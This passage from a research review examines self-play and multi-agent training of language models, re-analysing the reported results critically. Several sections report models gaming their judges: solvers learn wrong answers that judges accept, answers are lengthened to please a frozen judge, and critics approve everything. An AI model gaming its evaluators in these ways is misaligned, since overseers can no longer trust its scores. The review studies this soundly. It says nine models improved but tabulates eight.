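| Agents in training | Alone | Majority vote | AutoGen | Debate | Outputs generated in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +7.9 | −0.2 | 48,000 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +1.2 | 192,000 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +9.8 | +1.8 | 768,000 |

A single agent that solved, criticised and scored its own work gained almost nothing outside AutoGen. Within AutoGen it gained 20.8 points on GSM8K, more than the four-agent system did, so this improvement doesn't depend on having several agents.

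The last column suggests that the amount of training data could also explain the other results. Four agents generated 16 times as much material as one agent, or about four times as much per agent. Token count rose from 1.6 billion to 25.2 billion and memory use from 120 to 480 gigabytes, although running the agents in parallel kept training time at around 12 hours. To separate the effect of interacting with other agents from the effect of more training, a single agent would need to train on as many outputs as each of the four did.

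Xue and colleagues also replaced one of two Qwen agents with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The average gain rose from 0.3 to 2.2 points for agents answering alone, but fell from 9.7 to 6.6 in AutoGen. They measured these gains against untrained Qwen rather than an untrained mixed pair, so some of the difference may come simply from including Llama.

### Judges that drift

In CoMAS, the same model solves and judges, so its judging standards can change as it learns. In two altered versions of the system, these standards moved in opposite directions.

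The first version had no critics, and agents scored the solutions directly. The average reward started near 0.8 and fell as the agents became stricter. In one example, a solver calculated that a chemical reaction would leave 0.323 moles of hydrogen, within 1% of the right answer. The scorer gave the solution a score of 1, partly because it didn't use the volume of the container, which cancels out.

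The second version had no separate scorer. Critics voted on each solution, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critics earned reward for agreeing with one another. The agents learned to approve everything, and the reward climbed towards 1. This resembles the collapse under self-consistency rewards, but the verdicts became identical rather than the answers. In one example, a solver found a voltage of 0.95 volts where the correct value is about 16 millionths of a volt. One critic reported a calculation error, repeated the same calculation and declared the answer correct.

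The version without critics and the version without a scorer both ended below the untrained model on average, which Xue and colleagues take as proof that the full design is critical. The drops were small, though. Without critics, the average fell by 0.8 points for agents answering alone and 0.7 with majority voting. Without a scorer, it fell by 0.04 and 0.3. When every solution earns the maximum reward, the update has almost no signal to learn from, so a judge that approves everything may stop progress without making the solver much worse.

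The comparison with the full system is probably also uneven, because Xue and colleagues say they used two agents for these ablations but give the four-agent scores for the full system. With two agents, the full system gained 0.3 points alone and 0.9 with voting, so the advantage of having both critics and scorers is smaller than it looks.

### Why a reward of one half doesn't show progress

In the full system, each agent's average reward stayed near 0.5. An individual agent's average can differ from 0.5, so this shows that no agent kept beating the others. Xue and colleagues see it as a sign of stable training, but the solver's and critic's rewards add up to 1 for every solution, so the average across the group is always 0.5. It would be the same if every solution were perfect and every objection failed, or if every solution were wrong and every critic found the mistake.

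Even a curve for solutions alone would show only how well solvers did against critics. It would stay flat if both improved, or both got worse, at the same pace.

Measuring progress therefore requires a comparison with true answers, which Xue and colleagues made with an outside verifier. The table shows the model's accuracy on validation questions, the precision of the rewards (the share of favourably scored solutions that were right) and their recall (the share of right solutions that got a favourable score):

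| Training step | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4 | 39.5 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| 20 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 29.0 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the gains come from increasingly accurate rewards, not from reward hacking. But the judge's precision would rise with the solver's accuracy even if the judge did not improve. A judge that picked solutions at random would have a precision equal to the solver's accuracy, and the measured precision was only 1 to 4 points higher. Recall also fell after step 10.

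If the audited solutions were right as often as the validation answers, the judge favoured 20% of right solutions and 19% of wrong ones at first, and 29% and 24% by the end. The difference between these rates, which Rad and colleagues call *J*, rose from about 0.01 to 0.05. Training should be very slow when *J* is this small, which would fit the small single-agent gains.

### One model in three roles

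Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, added a proposer. One 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes questions, answers them and judges both. The judge scores answers and questions from 1 to 10, and the system converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Any factual or arithmetical error should limit an answer to a score of 3, and so should a question that can't be solved. The rewards are:

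- **Proposer:** the average of the question's quality score, its difficulty and a format score. Difficulty is 1 minus the average score of five answers.
- **Solver:** the average of the judge's score and a format score.
- **Judge:** a format score only.

Like the scorer in CoMAS, this judge gets no reward for correct verdicts. It also shares its weights with the solver, so training on questions and answers can change its verdicts.

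To prevent degenerate questions, the training pool includes only questions with a quality score of at least 0.7, and the proposer loses reward for low quality or a missing format tag. However, the proposer's rewards are added, whereas Bailey and colleagues multiplied theirs. Suppose an impossible question scores 0.2 for quality and its answers average 0.1. The proposer earns 0.2 for quality, 0.9 for difficulty (1 minus the answer average) and 1 for format, which average 0.70. A clear but easy question, with 0.9 for quality and 0.9 for the answers, earns it (0.9 + 0.1 + 1)/3, or only 0.67. The filter would keep the impossible question out of the pool, but training would still teach the proposer to prefer it to the easy one.

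The filter also depends on the judge's standard for a good question. One high-scoring question asked which of four salt solutions was best for a sore throat, given that the solution should have a neutral pH and not taste bitter. Two of the options add baking soda, and the question gives no clear reason to choose between them.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of starting the loop. Average scores on 22 benchmarks were:

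| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3 |
| Absolute Zero, 100 steps | 57.7 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 16 questions written by the model | 58.5 |
| Supervised training on 967 human-made questions with answers | 53.9 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, every new question based on an earlier one | 57.1 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, every new question written from scratch | 58.2 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, about half of each | 59.9 |

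The last three versions began with the same 967 questions, but without the answers. The best gain, 4.5 points, therefore depends on human-made questions like those in many of the tests. The version that started with its own questions gained 3.2 points, partly because its score on SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 78.2 to 92.3. The text given to the model in SQuAD contains the answers, so the model may have mostly learned to present them better. Its score on MATH also rose, from 60.4 to 68.2.

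The best score fell to 57.8 without training the solver role, 57.9 without training the proposer and 57.2 without training the judge. More than half of the gain therefore remained even when the solver role was not trained. The roles share their weights, so practice at writing questions or producing readable output can change how the model answers. These benchmark gains are thus weak evidence that the judge's scores trained the solver to answer correctly.

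The ablations also seem noisy. The judge's only reward is the format score, so removing format scores from the whole system should stop the judge from learning, much like turning off its training. Yet that version scored 59.4, over 2 points higher than the one without judge training. Random variation between runs may be as large as the supposed contribution of each role. Removing the question filter had the largest effect, lowering the score to 56.2.

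### A frozen judge with written criteria

One way to stop a judge from drifting is not to train it. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the base model as the judge and trains a separate proposer and solver. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task, such as a long question, a summary or a plan. The judge reads the same article and writes a list of criteria for a good answer. The solver can search Wikipedia but doesn't see the article or the criteria. Its score is the share of the criteria that its answer meets, according to the judge.

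This gives the judge information that the solver lacks, so the judge can do more than decide whether an answer sounds right. It also means the loop is not closed, even though Kwan and colleagues call it "data-free".

They compared SCOPE with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated prompts, for which stronger models had written the criteria. The same base model graded the answers in both. The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks and seven sets of short factual questions:

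| Base model | Open-ended: base | Curated | SCOPE | Factual: base | Curated | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

A different model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the open-ended tests, but it might share some of the training judge's preferences. The factual questions are better evidence because they have reference answers. Some of the first-round gain came from learning to use the search tool, but the factual scores rose another 3.7 to 7.3 points between the first and third rounds.

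The frozen judge was still easy to exploit. It tended to score long answers higher, so Kwan and colleagues had added a length penalty. They had also added a check that each task was about its source article. Without the length penalty, Qwen3-8B shortened its reasoning to leave room for longer answers, and its open-ended average fell to 32.8, almost 5 points below the base model. Without the check, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks of medium difficulty, and the average fell to 37.4. Both versions performed about as well as the full system for two rounds before failing in the third.

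The choice of model to write the criteria mattered more than the choice of model to grade with them. Varying the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average score by at most 0.7 points. Replacing the usual 8-billion-parameter criteria writer with a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the smaller model's criteria often left out specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could pass. Using a 32-billion-parameter model to write the criteria raised the average by only 0.5 points.

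SCOPE rewards the proposer most when the solver meets half of the criteria. The solver's average score stayed close to that level over three rounds, at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48, while its benchmark results improved. When the proposer stopped training after the first round, the solver's average score rose to 0.71, but its benchmark average reached only 40.5, compared with 43.1 when the proposer kept training.

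In a longer run with Qwen3-8B, the open-ended average after each of six rounds was 39.7, 41.9, 43.1, 43.9, 44.4 and 44.8. If each gain stayed at about two thirds of the previous one, the score would level off at around 45.6. Six scores are too few to establish a ceiling, but the gains were clearly shrinking.

### When answers become more convincing

A judge can become less reliable without changing if the solver learns which wrong answers the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this by having Qwen3-4B judge its own answers to GSM8K questions, then training it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected for the same question. The model answered without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou used the true answers only to check the model's answers, not to train it.

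After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Zhou also had the original judge, frozen before training, grade the new answers. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

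Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for them rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. When Zhou used this three-model agreement as the training reward, that share rose to 73%.

Having the judge write down its own answer before considering the solver's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was only told to recalculate. The judge could solve these problems about 93% of the time, so seeing a proposed answer had apparently misled it. The method needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that it can compare with its own, so it doesn't work directly for essays. It also didn't raise the solver's accuracy when Zhou used it as the training reward.

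The size of the problem depends on how often the solver is wrong. If *a* is its accuracy, then

acceptance rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate − *a* × false-negative rate

If the solver's accuracy is *a*, the judge can overestimate it by at most 1 − *a*, which is 80 points at 20% accuracy but only 10 at 90%. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the difference after training was 9 points. The effect was also weaker with Llama as both solver and judge, and with Gemma it appeared in only three of five runs. Self-play is most useful on tasks that the solver often gets wrong, which is also where this kind of judge can mislead it most.

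Other kinds of optimisation can exploit a judge too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it learned to copy wording the judge favoured, not because its work became more precise.

### Grounded comparisons and longer runs

Zhou's control run is the cleanest comparison between a judge's reward and a grounded one, but it used a single judge and no critics. Zhou notes that debate, in which an opponent can expose an error, is a separate mechanism. A similar experiment on CoMAS would replace only the scores with true results, keeping the discussions, questions and amount of training the same.

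Xue and colleagues compared CoMAS with MAPoRL, a method that trains agents through debate, and used a rule-based verifier as MAPoRL's reward. Over five evaluations of agents answering alone, CoMAS gained an average of 2.0 points and MAPoRL gained 1.3. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but their discussions differed and the paper doesn't show that they used equal amounts of computation, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues compared Multi-Agent Evolve with Absolute Zero, which has a grounded reward, but trained Absolute Zero for 100 steps and their own system for over 250. Multi-Agent Evolve's lead of 0.8 points is therefore weak evidence about which reward is better.

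Nobody outside the original teams seems to have audited the judges in CoMAS, Multi-Agent Evolve or SCOPE. CoMAS checks its own rewards against true answers, while Multi-Agent Evolve reports benchmark scores without checking the judge's verdicts. An audit of SCOPE would need people to check the criteria against the source articles and then grade a sample of answers.

The runs are also short compared with earlier ones that collapsed. Under majority voting, Shafayat and colleagues' model made 200,000 to 300,000 attempts before its performance peaked. Multi-Agent Evolve's solver trained on roughly 40,000 answers, and each CoMAS agent on about 64,000 solutions. SCOPE's six-round run reached about 250,000 answers and was still improving slightly, but it used a frozen judge and outside documents.

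## Training several different agents together

A model that judges copies of itself tends to miss mistakes it would also make. Agents that differ might do better. In CoMAS, for example, agents trained in a mixed pair of Qwen and Llama improved more at answering alone than agents trained in a pair of Qwens.

Suppose three agents answer the same ten questions, and each always gets three wrong. If they all miss the same three, a majority vote gets seven right, the same as one agent alone. If no two miss the same question, the vote gets all ten right, because at least two agents answer each question correctly. Asking one agent three times would not help, because it would miss the same questions each time.

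Agents might also help one another by specialising in different roles, or by competing against opponents that improve as they do. But agents that learn from one another's answers may become alike and end up with the same blind spots.

A group of agents also takes more computation to train and run than a single model, so a fair test gives the single model the same total computation to use for extra attempts or extra training. It also matters whether a method changes the models' weights or only the prompts or instruction files that the models read.

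### Separate data for generators and critics

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) finetuned six copies of one base model, three as generators and three as critics. The generators answer each question independently. Each critic then reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer. A majority vote over the final answers determines the training label, so the method doesn't need known correct answers.

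Each generator trains only on its own answers that match the label. Each critic trains only on its own debates that end with the majority answer, including some that began with a different one. Since no two agents train on the same data, they can develop different ways of solving problems.

The table shows accuracy on 500 problems from the easier levels of MATH:

| | Phi-3 (4 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) |
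|---|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Untrained agents in debate | 53.4 | 18.2 |
| Group after one round of training | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| Group after five rounds | 66.0 | 28.2 |

For comparison, Subramaniam and colleagues fine-tuned one model and had copies of it debate. The model's accuracy stopped rising after one round and then fell. On Phi-3, this version scored 56.8 after the first round, 2 points behind the group, a difference within the margin of error. The evidence for separate training therefore comes mainly from the later rounds.

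The single model's answers also became more alike, while the group's stayed varied. One measure of variety was the probability that one critic assigned to the other critics' answers, with a lower probability indicating more variety. Making the single model's answers more random worked less well than training separate agents. Variety may also have kept the votes useful, since voting can't correct a mistake if all the agents give the same answer.

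Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that their group of agents, with six sets of weights to train and run, needs much more compute than a single model. More of the same training would probably not have helped a single model whose accuracy was already falling. But the same compute could have been used for a larger model, which they did not test.

### An opponent that keeps improving

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the weights of one model by having it play both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) and a negotiation over resources that the two players value differently. The winner gets a reward of 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. The players' goals are exactly opposed, so this setup resembles AlphaZero more than a proposer-solver setup does.

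One side of a game often has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average reward for each side of each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.2, so a win counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. For the second player, a win counts as +1.2 and a loss as −0.8. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

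After 400 training steps, the model did better on tests that had nothing to do with the games. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and includes models that learned by imitating 25,000 examples of play by a larger model:

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
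| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, already trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the base models' gains may therefore come from habits that other training also teaches, such as working through a problem before answering. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of games and the self-play model 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6%.

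Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to a collapse. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved at first, then levelled off, and it gained less on the benchmarks than with self-play.

They also report that the model trained against Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, which they interpret as exploiting a fixed opponent. The self-play model kept winning 51% to 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, which they see as continued learning. But this rate, like the steady reward of one half in CoMAS, would look the same if the model had stopped improving, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

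These opponents also can't improve forever. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always leads to a draw, and game theorists have solved Kuhn poker exactly. Once a model plays such games well, it has little left to learn from playing more of them.

### Later checks of the transfer

In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the model scored 50% before training and 45% after, whereas the original paper reported 61.6% after training. The drop is only two problems, but the rerun clearly didn't reproduce the large gain. It did reproduce the gain on Minerva, where the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%.

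Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins also reinforces tricks that work only in one game. Knowing that a king beats a queen doesn't help with algebra, but listing the possible cases and calculating expected values might. They had GPT-4 score how general the reasoning in each game was and how well it developed, then used the scores to adjust the rewards. AMC-23 accuracy rose to 60%, but training relied on an outside judge.

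Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, first had models imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and then trained them with self-play. With SPIRAL's three games, the average scores on 13 benchmarks were:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
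| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Self-play added only 0.2 to 1.9 points, and Mistral-Nemo ended no better than it started. This suggests that self-play on these games adds little once a model has learned to reason by imitation. These runs don't refute the original result, because they didn't start self-play directly from the base models.

Training on a wider variety of games gave better results. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games. In the imitation stage, training on 23 families of games instead of 4, with the same number of examples, raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all the families included, using more than about 1,000 examples made no difference.

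Self-play on the larger collection added another 0.3 to 2.8 points with a new method for estimating each side's average reward. With SPIRAL's running averages, scores peaked early and then fell well below where self-play had started. The collection contains hundreds of variants, so the model plays each one too rarely for a separate running average to be reliable.

### Agents that choose whom to copy

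Other systems change only text, without changing the model's weights. In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had one agent rewrite the prompt of another that played the board game Settlers of Catan, and kept the best prompt from ten rounds. With Claude 3.7, the average score rose from 3.7 to 7.2 victory points, but with Mistral Large it rose only from 3.6 to 3.7. The final scores come from ten games each. The study also didn't include a single agent with the same number of attempts for comparison, so the result doesn't show that dividing the work helped.

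Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, made the comparison at equal cost. Each of their agents works on its own tasks for its own reward. In each round, it can improve its own method, copy another agent's, or do neither, and then it acts. Thinking, searching, copying and acting all draw on one token budget. The advantage of a social group, whose agents can see one another's methods, over the same number of solo learners is

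advantage(*C*) = performance of the social group at cost *C* − performance of the solo learners at cost *C*

The cost *C* counts every token that every agent uses, so the tokens used to make a discovery always count toward the group's total. This differs from performance per token, which a group can raise just by ending its search early.

The first experiment used a multi-armed bandit, a standard test of how an agent balances exploring and using what it knows. There were 25 options (called arms) with different average payoffs, and ten agents each chose one per round for 100 rounds. Social agents could see which arm another agent had chosen in the previous round and what it had earned. The table compares social groups with solo learners, with standard errors for the last column:

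| Model | Reward per token | Total reward | Reward per round at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −30% | +1.5% | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −42% | +4.0% | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −52% | −20.7% | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

All three models earned less per token when they could see one another, but only GPT-OSS's drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No difference at equal cost was significant.

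Information from other agents was useful, since a simple algorithm that decided whom to observe earned about 0.26 more per round than its solo version. When GPT-OSS agents copied an arm, it was better than any they had found alone in 93% of the cases that Jha and colleagues could compare. Copying helped each agent immediately, but the agents then crowded onto the copied arms and tried fewer others, so the group had fewer discoveries to copy later.

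Some agents also ran out of tokens while deciding whom to observe. Qwen's social agents chose an arm in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for its solo agents.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half of the budget for acting raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 points. Requiring independent search in 15% of turns made GPT-OSS's agents try more arms. Neither change made social agents reliably better than solo agents under the same rules, so the two problems don't fully explain the result.

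### Copying and revising skill files

In the second experiment, the agents could write and improve their own methods. Groups of five agents used GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash to revise skill files, which are written instructions that a model reads before a task. The tasks came from IFBench, which tests whether an answer follows several instructions at once. The agents learned from 100 examples over 49 rounds, and Jha and colleagues tested their files on 200 others. The model weights stayed fixed.

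At equal cost, the social groups scored 0.14 points higher with GPT-OSS and 0.98 points higher with GLM. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.85, so neither difference was significant. Each condition had only six groups, so the true gain with GLM could still be two points or more.

Seeing other agents' files changed how the groups learned. GLM's social groups averaged 1.3 points higher than the solo learners over training, but the solo learners had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's groups used about a third fewer learning tokens, with similar accuracy. Part of that reduction came from the rules, which required a 100-example test for new revisions but not for copied files.

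The agents built on one another's work. By the end, 83% of GPT-OSS's files and 57% of GLM's had been revised by one agent, then copied and revised again by another. But the files came from few independent starting points. On average, the five final files in a GPT-OSS group descended from a single first revision, compared with 4.8 among solo learners. For GLM, the figures were 2.3 and 5. This resembles the loss of variety in a single proposer, except that here the loss spreads through copying.

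The timing of copying also mattered. Jha and colleagues gave each agent exactly four chances to observe another. GLM's groups finished 2.4 points higher when these chances were spread over the whole run than when they all came in the first ten rounds. Early on, many files were still unchanged from the shared original, so there was less worth copying.

A rule that chose at random when and whom to copy also did fairly well. For GLM, it scored 1.6 points higher than a solo search at equal cost, a difference that was significant before correction. So copying may be worth its cost, and the models may be poor at deciding when to do it.

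All five agents in the experiment used the same model and the same 100 examples, so copying one another brought in no new data. Groups of different models, or agents with different tasks, might have more to learn from one another.

### Alternating between workflows and weights

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, changed both text and weights. Their method, MASS, uses copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, for every role. Each cycle has two stages:

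- **Workflow search (text).** The model writes a plan for a team of agents. The plan gives each agent's role, what it must report back and the order in which the agents work. The team carries out a research task, the model compares the result with the best one so far, and then it revises the plan.
- **Fine-tuning (weights).** The team repeats each task 18 times with the best plan, and the model ranks the results. It then trains on the 15 best runs, with the plan removed from the prompt, so that it learns to organise the work without being given a plan.

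The improved model then starts the next cycle. The training data for the first cycle consisted of 119 runs on eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the base model's on four research benchmarks. That ratio counts only the tokens the finished model writes during the test, not the cost of searching for plans, producing training runs or fine-tuning. The scores themselves changed less evenly:

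| Benchmark | Base model | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, per cent | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench, out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, share of criteria met | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench, normalised score | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, per cent | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, per cent | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

On DSBench, the score rose by only 2%, so the ratio improved mainly because the output was shorter. Scores fell slightly on the two benchmarks outside research, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

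The largest gain, on MLR-Bench, came from the model finishing more papers. It had two hours to produce each research paper, and a missing paper scored zero. It delivered 50 of 60 papers, up from 31, while the average score of delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. The extra papers may have been on harder tasks, so the lower average doesn't prove that quality fell, but there is no sign that it rose. AstaBench shows the same pattern.

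It is also unclear how much teamwork contributed. None of the MLR-Bench runs delegated work to another agent. On the private tasks, delegation increased from 1 run in 110 to 87. But the first-cycle model won only 53.5% of comparisons with the base model when Lee and colleagues told both to organise a team. The base model could already coordinate a team when asked, and much of what training added was a tendency to do so unprompted.

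Lee and colleagues also compared training on team runs with training on solo runs. The model trained on team runs beat the base model in 68.3% of comparisons, against 64.0% for a model trained on about 1.4 times as many tokens from solo runs. Each team run took about 2.4 times as many tokens to generate as a solo run, so the two models did not use equal compute. The team data also covered eight tasks, while the solo data covered four. On the one task in this comparison that neither dataset included, the model trained on team runs won 48.3% of comparisons, the same as a model trained on a smaller set of solo runs.

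### What two cycles can show

The second MASS cycle shows that the updated model was still a usable starting point for further training, which a single cycle cannot show. On three held-out tasks, the model's win rate against the base model rose from 53.9% after one cycle to 69.9% after two, as judged by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 53.9% is weak evidence of improvement, because the model won more than half of the comparisons on only one of the three tasks.

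Some evidence also points to recursive improvement in Wen's sense, where gains make a system better at producing further gains. When the base model carried out plans written by the first-cycle model, the results beat those from its own plans in 64% of comparisons. The model's agreement with the outside judges also rose, from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two.

The second-cycle model beat the first-cycle model in 60.8% of comparisons, a higher rate than the first-cycle model had achieved against the base model. This is weak evidence that progress is speeding up, because it comes from only three tasks and one sequence of training runs. Gains over two cycles could equally be the start of steady progress or of a plateau.

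R-Zero, SCOPE without its length penalty, and the imitation-based method that Li and colleagues tested all seemed to be working well after two rounds but later stalled or got worse. MASS could do the same or continue to improve. To find out, researchers would need to run it for several more cycles, compare it with a single model given the same total budget, and count how many different plans remain after each cycle.

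## Adding outside information to the loop

Copies of one model that learn from the same examples can learn little from one another. Researchers can add new information by giving the proposer an outside source, such as a web page, a search engine or human-written questions, and having the solver answer without it. Self-play on real repositories already does this with other people's code. Liu, Qi and colleagues suggested searching for outside documents as one remedy but did not test it.

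Unequal access to information also makes ordinary questions easier to check. R-Zero had to rely on the solver's votes for labels, but a proposer that has just read the answer can supply a label independently of the solver.

### From a document to a reward

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents, half of them mathematical, and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver then answers the question without seeing the passage.

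One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149,600,000 km, and states that the Sun and Moon must look the same size for a solar eclipse to occur. At step 50 of training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. At step 480, it generated a harder question from the same passage. In this question, an alien moon as wide as ours orbits 374,000 km from its planet and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun, and the solver must choose the star's distance from four options. To do this, the solver has to recall the Sun's diameter, which is about 400 times the Moon's. The star must then be about 400 times as far away as the moon, or roughly 149.7 million km, and the closest option is the passage's figure for the Earth's distance from the Sun.

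The solver makes eight attempts to match the label, and the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate *s*:

reward = exp(−(*s*(1 − *s*) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The proposer receives a reward of 1 when four of the eight attempts are correct, 0.82 when two are, 0.37 when one is, and 0.04 when none or all are. It receives a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted question.

Suppose a passage says that the minor poet from the earlier example was born in 1951, and the solver answers 1950 half the time and 1951 the other half. Rewarding the answers that match the passage teaches the solver the year, which no closed loop could do. But the reward only selects among answers the solver already gives, so a solver that never says 1951 learns nothing. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by listing the correct answer, but they also reward lucky guesses. A solver that guesses blindly among four options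 would give the proposer an average reward of 0.68.

The label can also be wrong, because the proposer may misread the passage or reason incorrectly. SPICE checks the format of a question but not whether the answer follows from the text.

### What the documents added

The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. R-Zero got worse after five rounds, so its column shows its best result.

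| Base model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Documents, fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE leads throughout, but the underlying scores look odd. In 19 of the 44 model-benchmark combinations, its score equals the best of the other four to the decimal. Ties are common on small tests, but chance is unlikely to produce this many.

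The most important comparison here is an ablation on Qwen3-4B, which scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Training without documents therefore produced about 60% of the improvement. But it's unclear what the version without documents was. Absolute Zero also scored 40.7, and the paper's results for SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward are identical to Absolute Zero's own scores on all 11 benchmarks. If the score without documents comes from the same run, it is the score of a system trained on code, not of SPICE with its documents removed.

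Changing the kind of document gives clearer evidence that the content matters. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 40.3 on mathematics and 27.9 on general reasoning. Training with only mathematical documents raised these averages to 53.4 and 29.8, while training with only general documents raised them to 44.4 and 37.0.

### Checking a question against its evidence

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds the check that SPICE lacks. Its proposer starts from an answer, searches Wikipedia for facts connected to it, and writes a question. Before the question enters training, the solver must answer it from the proposer's search results, without searching. If the solver fails, the system discards the question. If it succeeds, the solver tries the question again with a search engine but without those results, and the proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate on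 this second task.

The proposer can still write questions that only make sense alongside the documents it was given. After reading five biographies, for example, it could ask who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from those five pages but has no definite answer for someone searching all of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in four unrelated documents, so that a question has to make clear what it is about. Compared with having no check, this raised the average score from 49.5 to 60.0 on simple factual questions and from 36.7 to 41.6 on questions that need several facts. With zero, one or seven unrelated documents, the average on questions that need several facts was only 35.9 to 38.2, so part of the gain on those questions may be chance.

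After 150 to 200 training steps, all nine models that they tried had improved on average over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| ZeroSearch-7B | 43.6 | 45.9 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| R-Search-7B | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8 | 56.9 |
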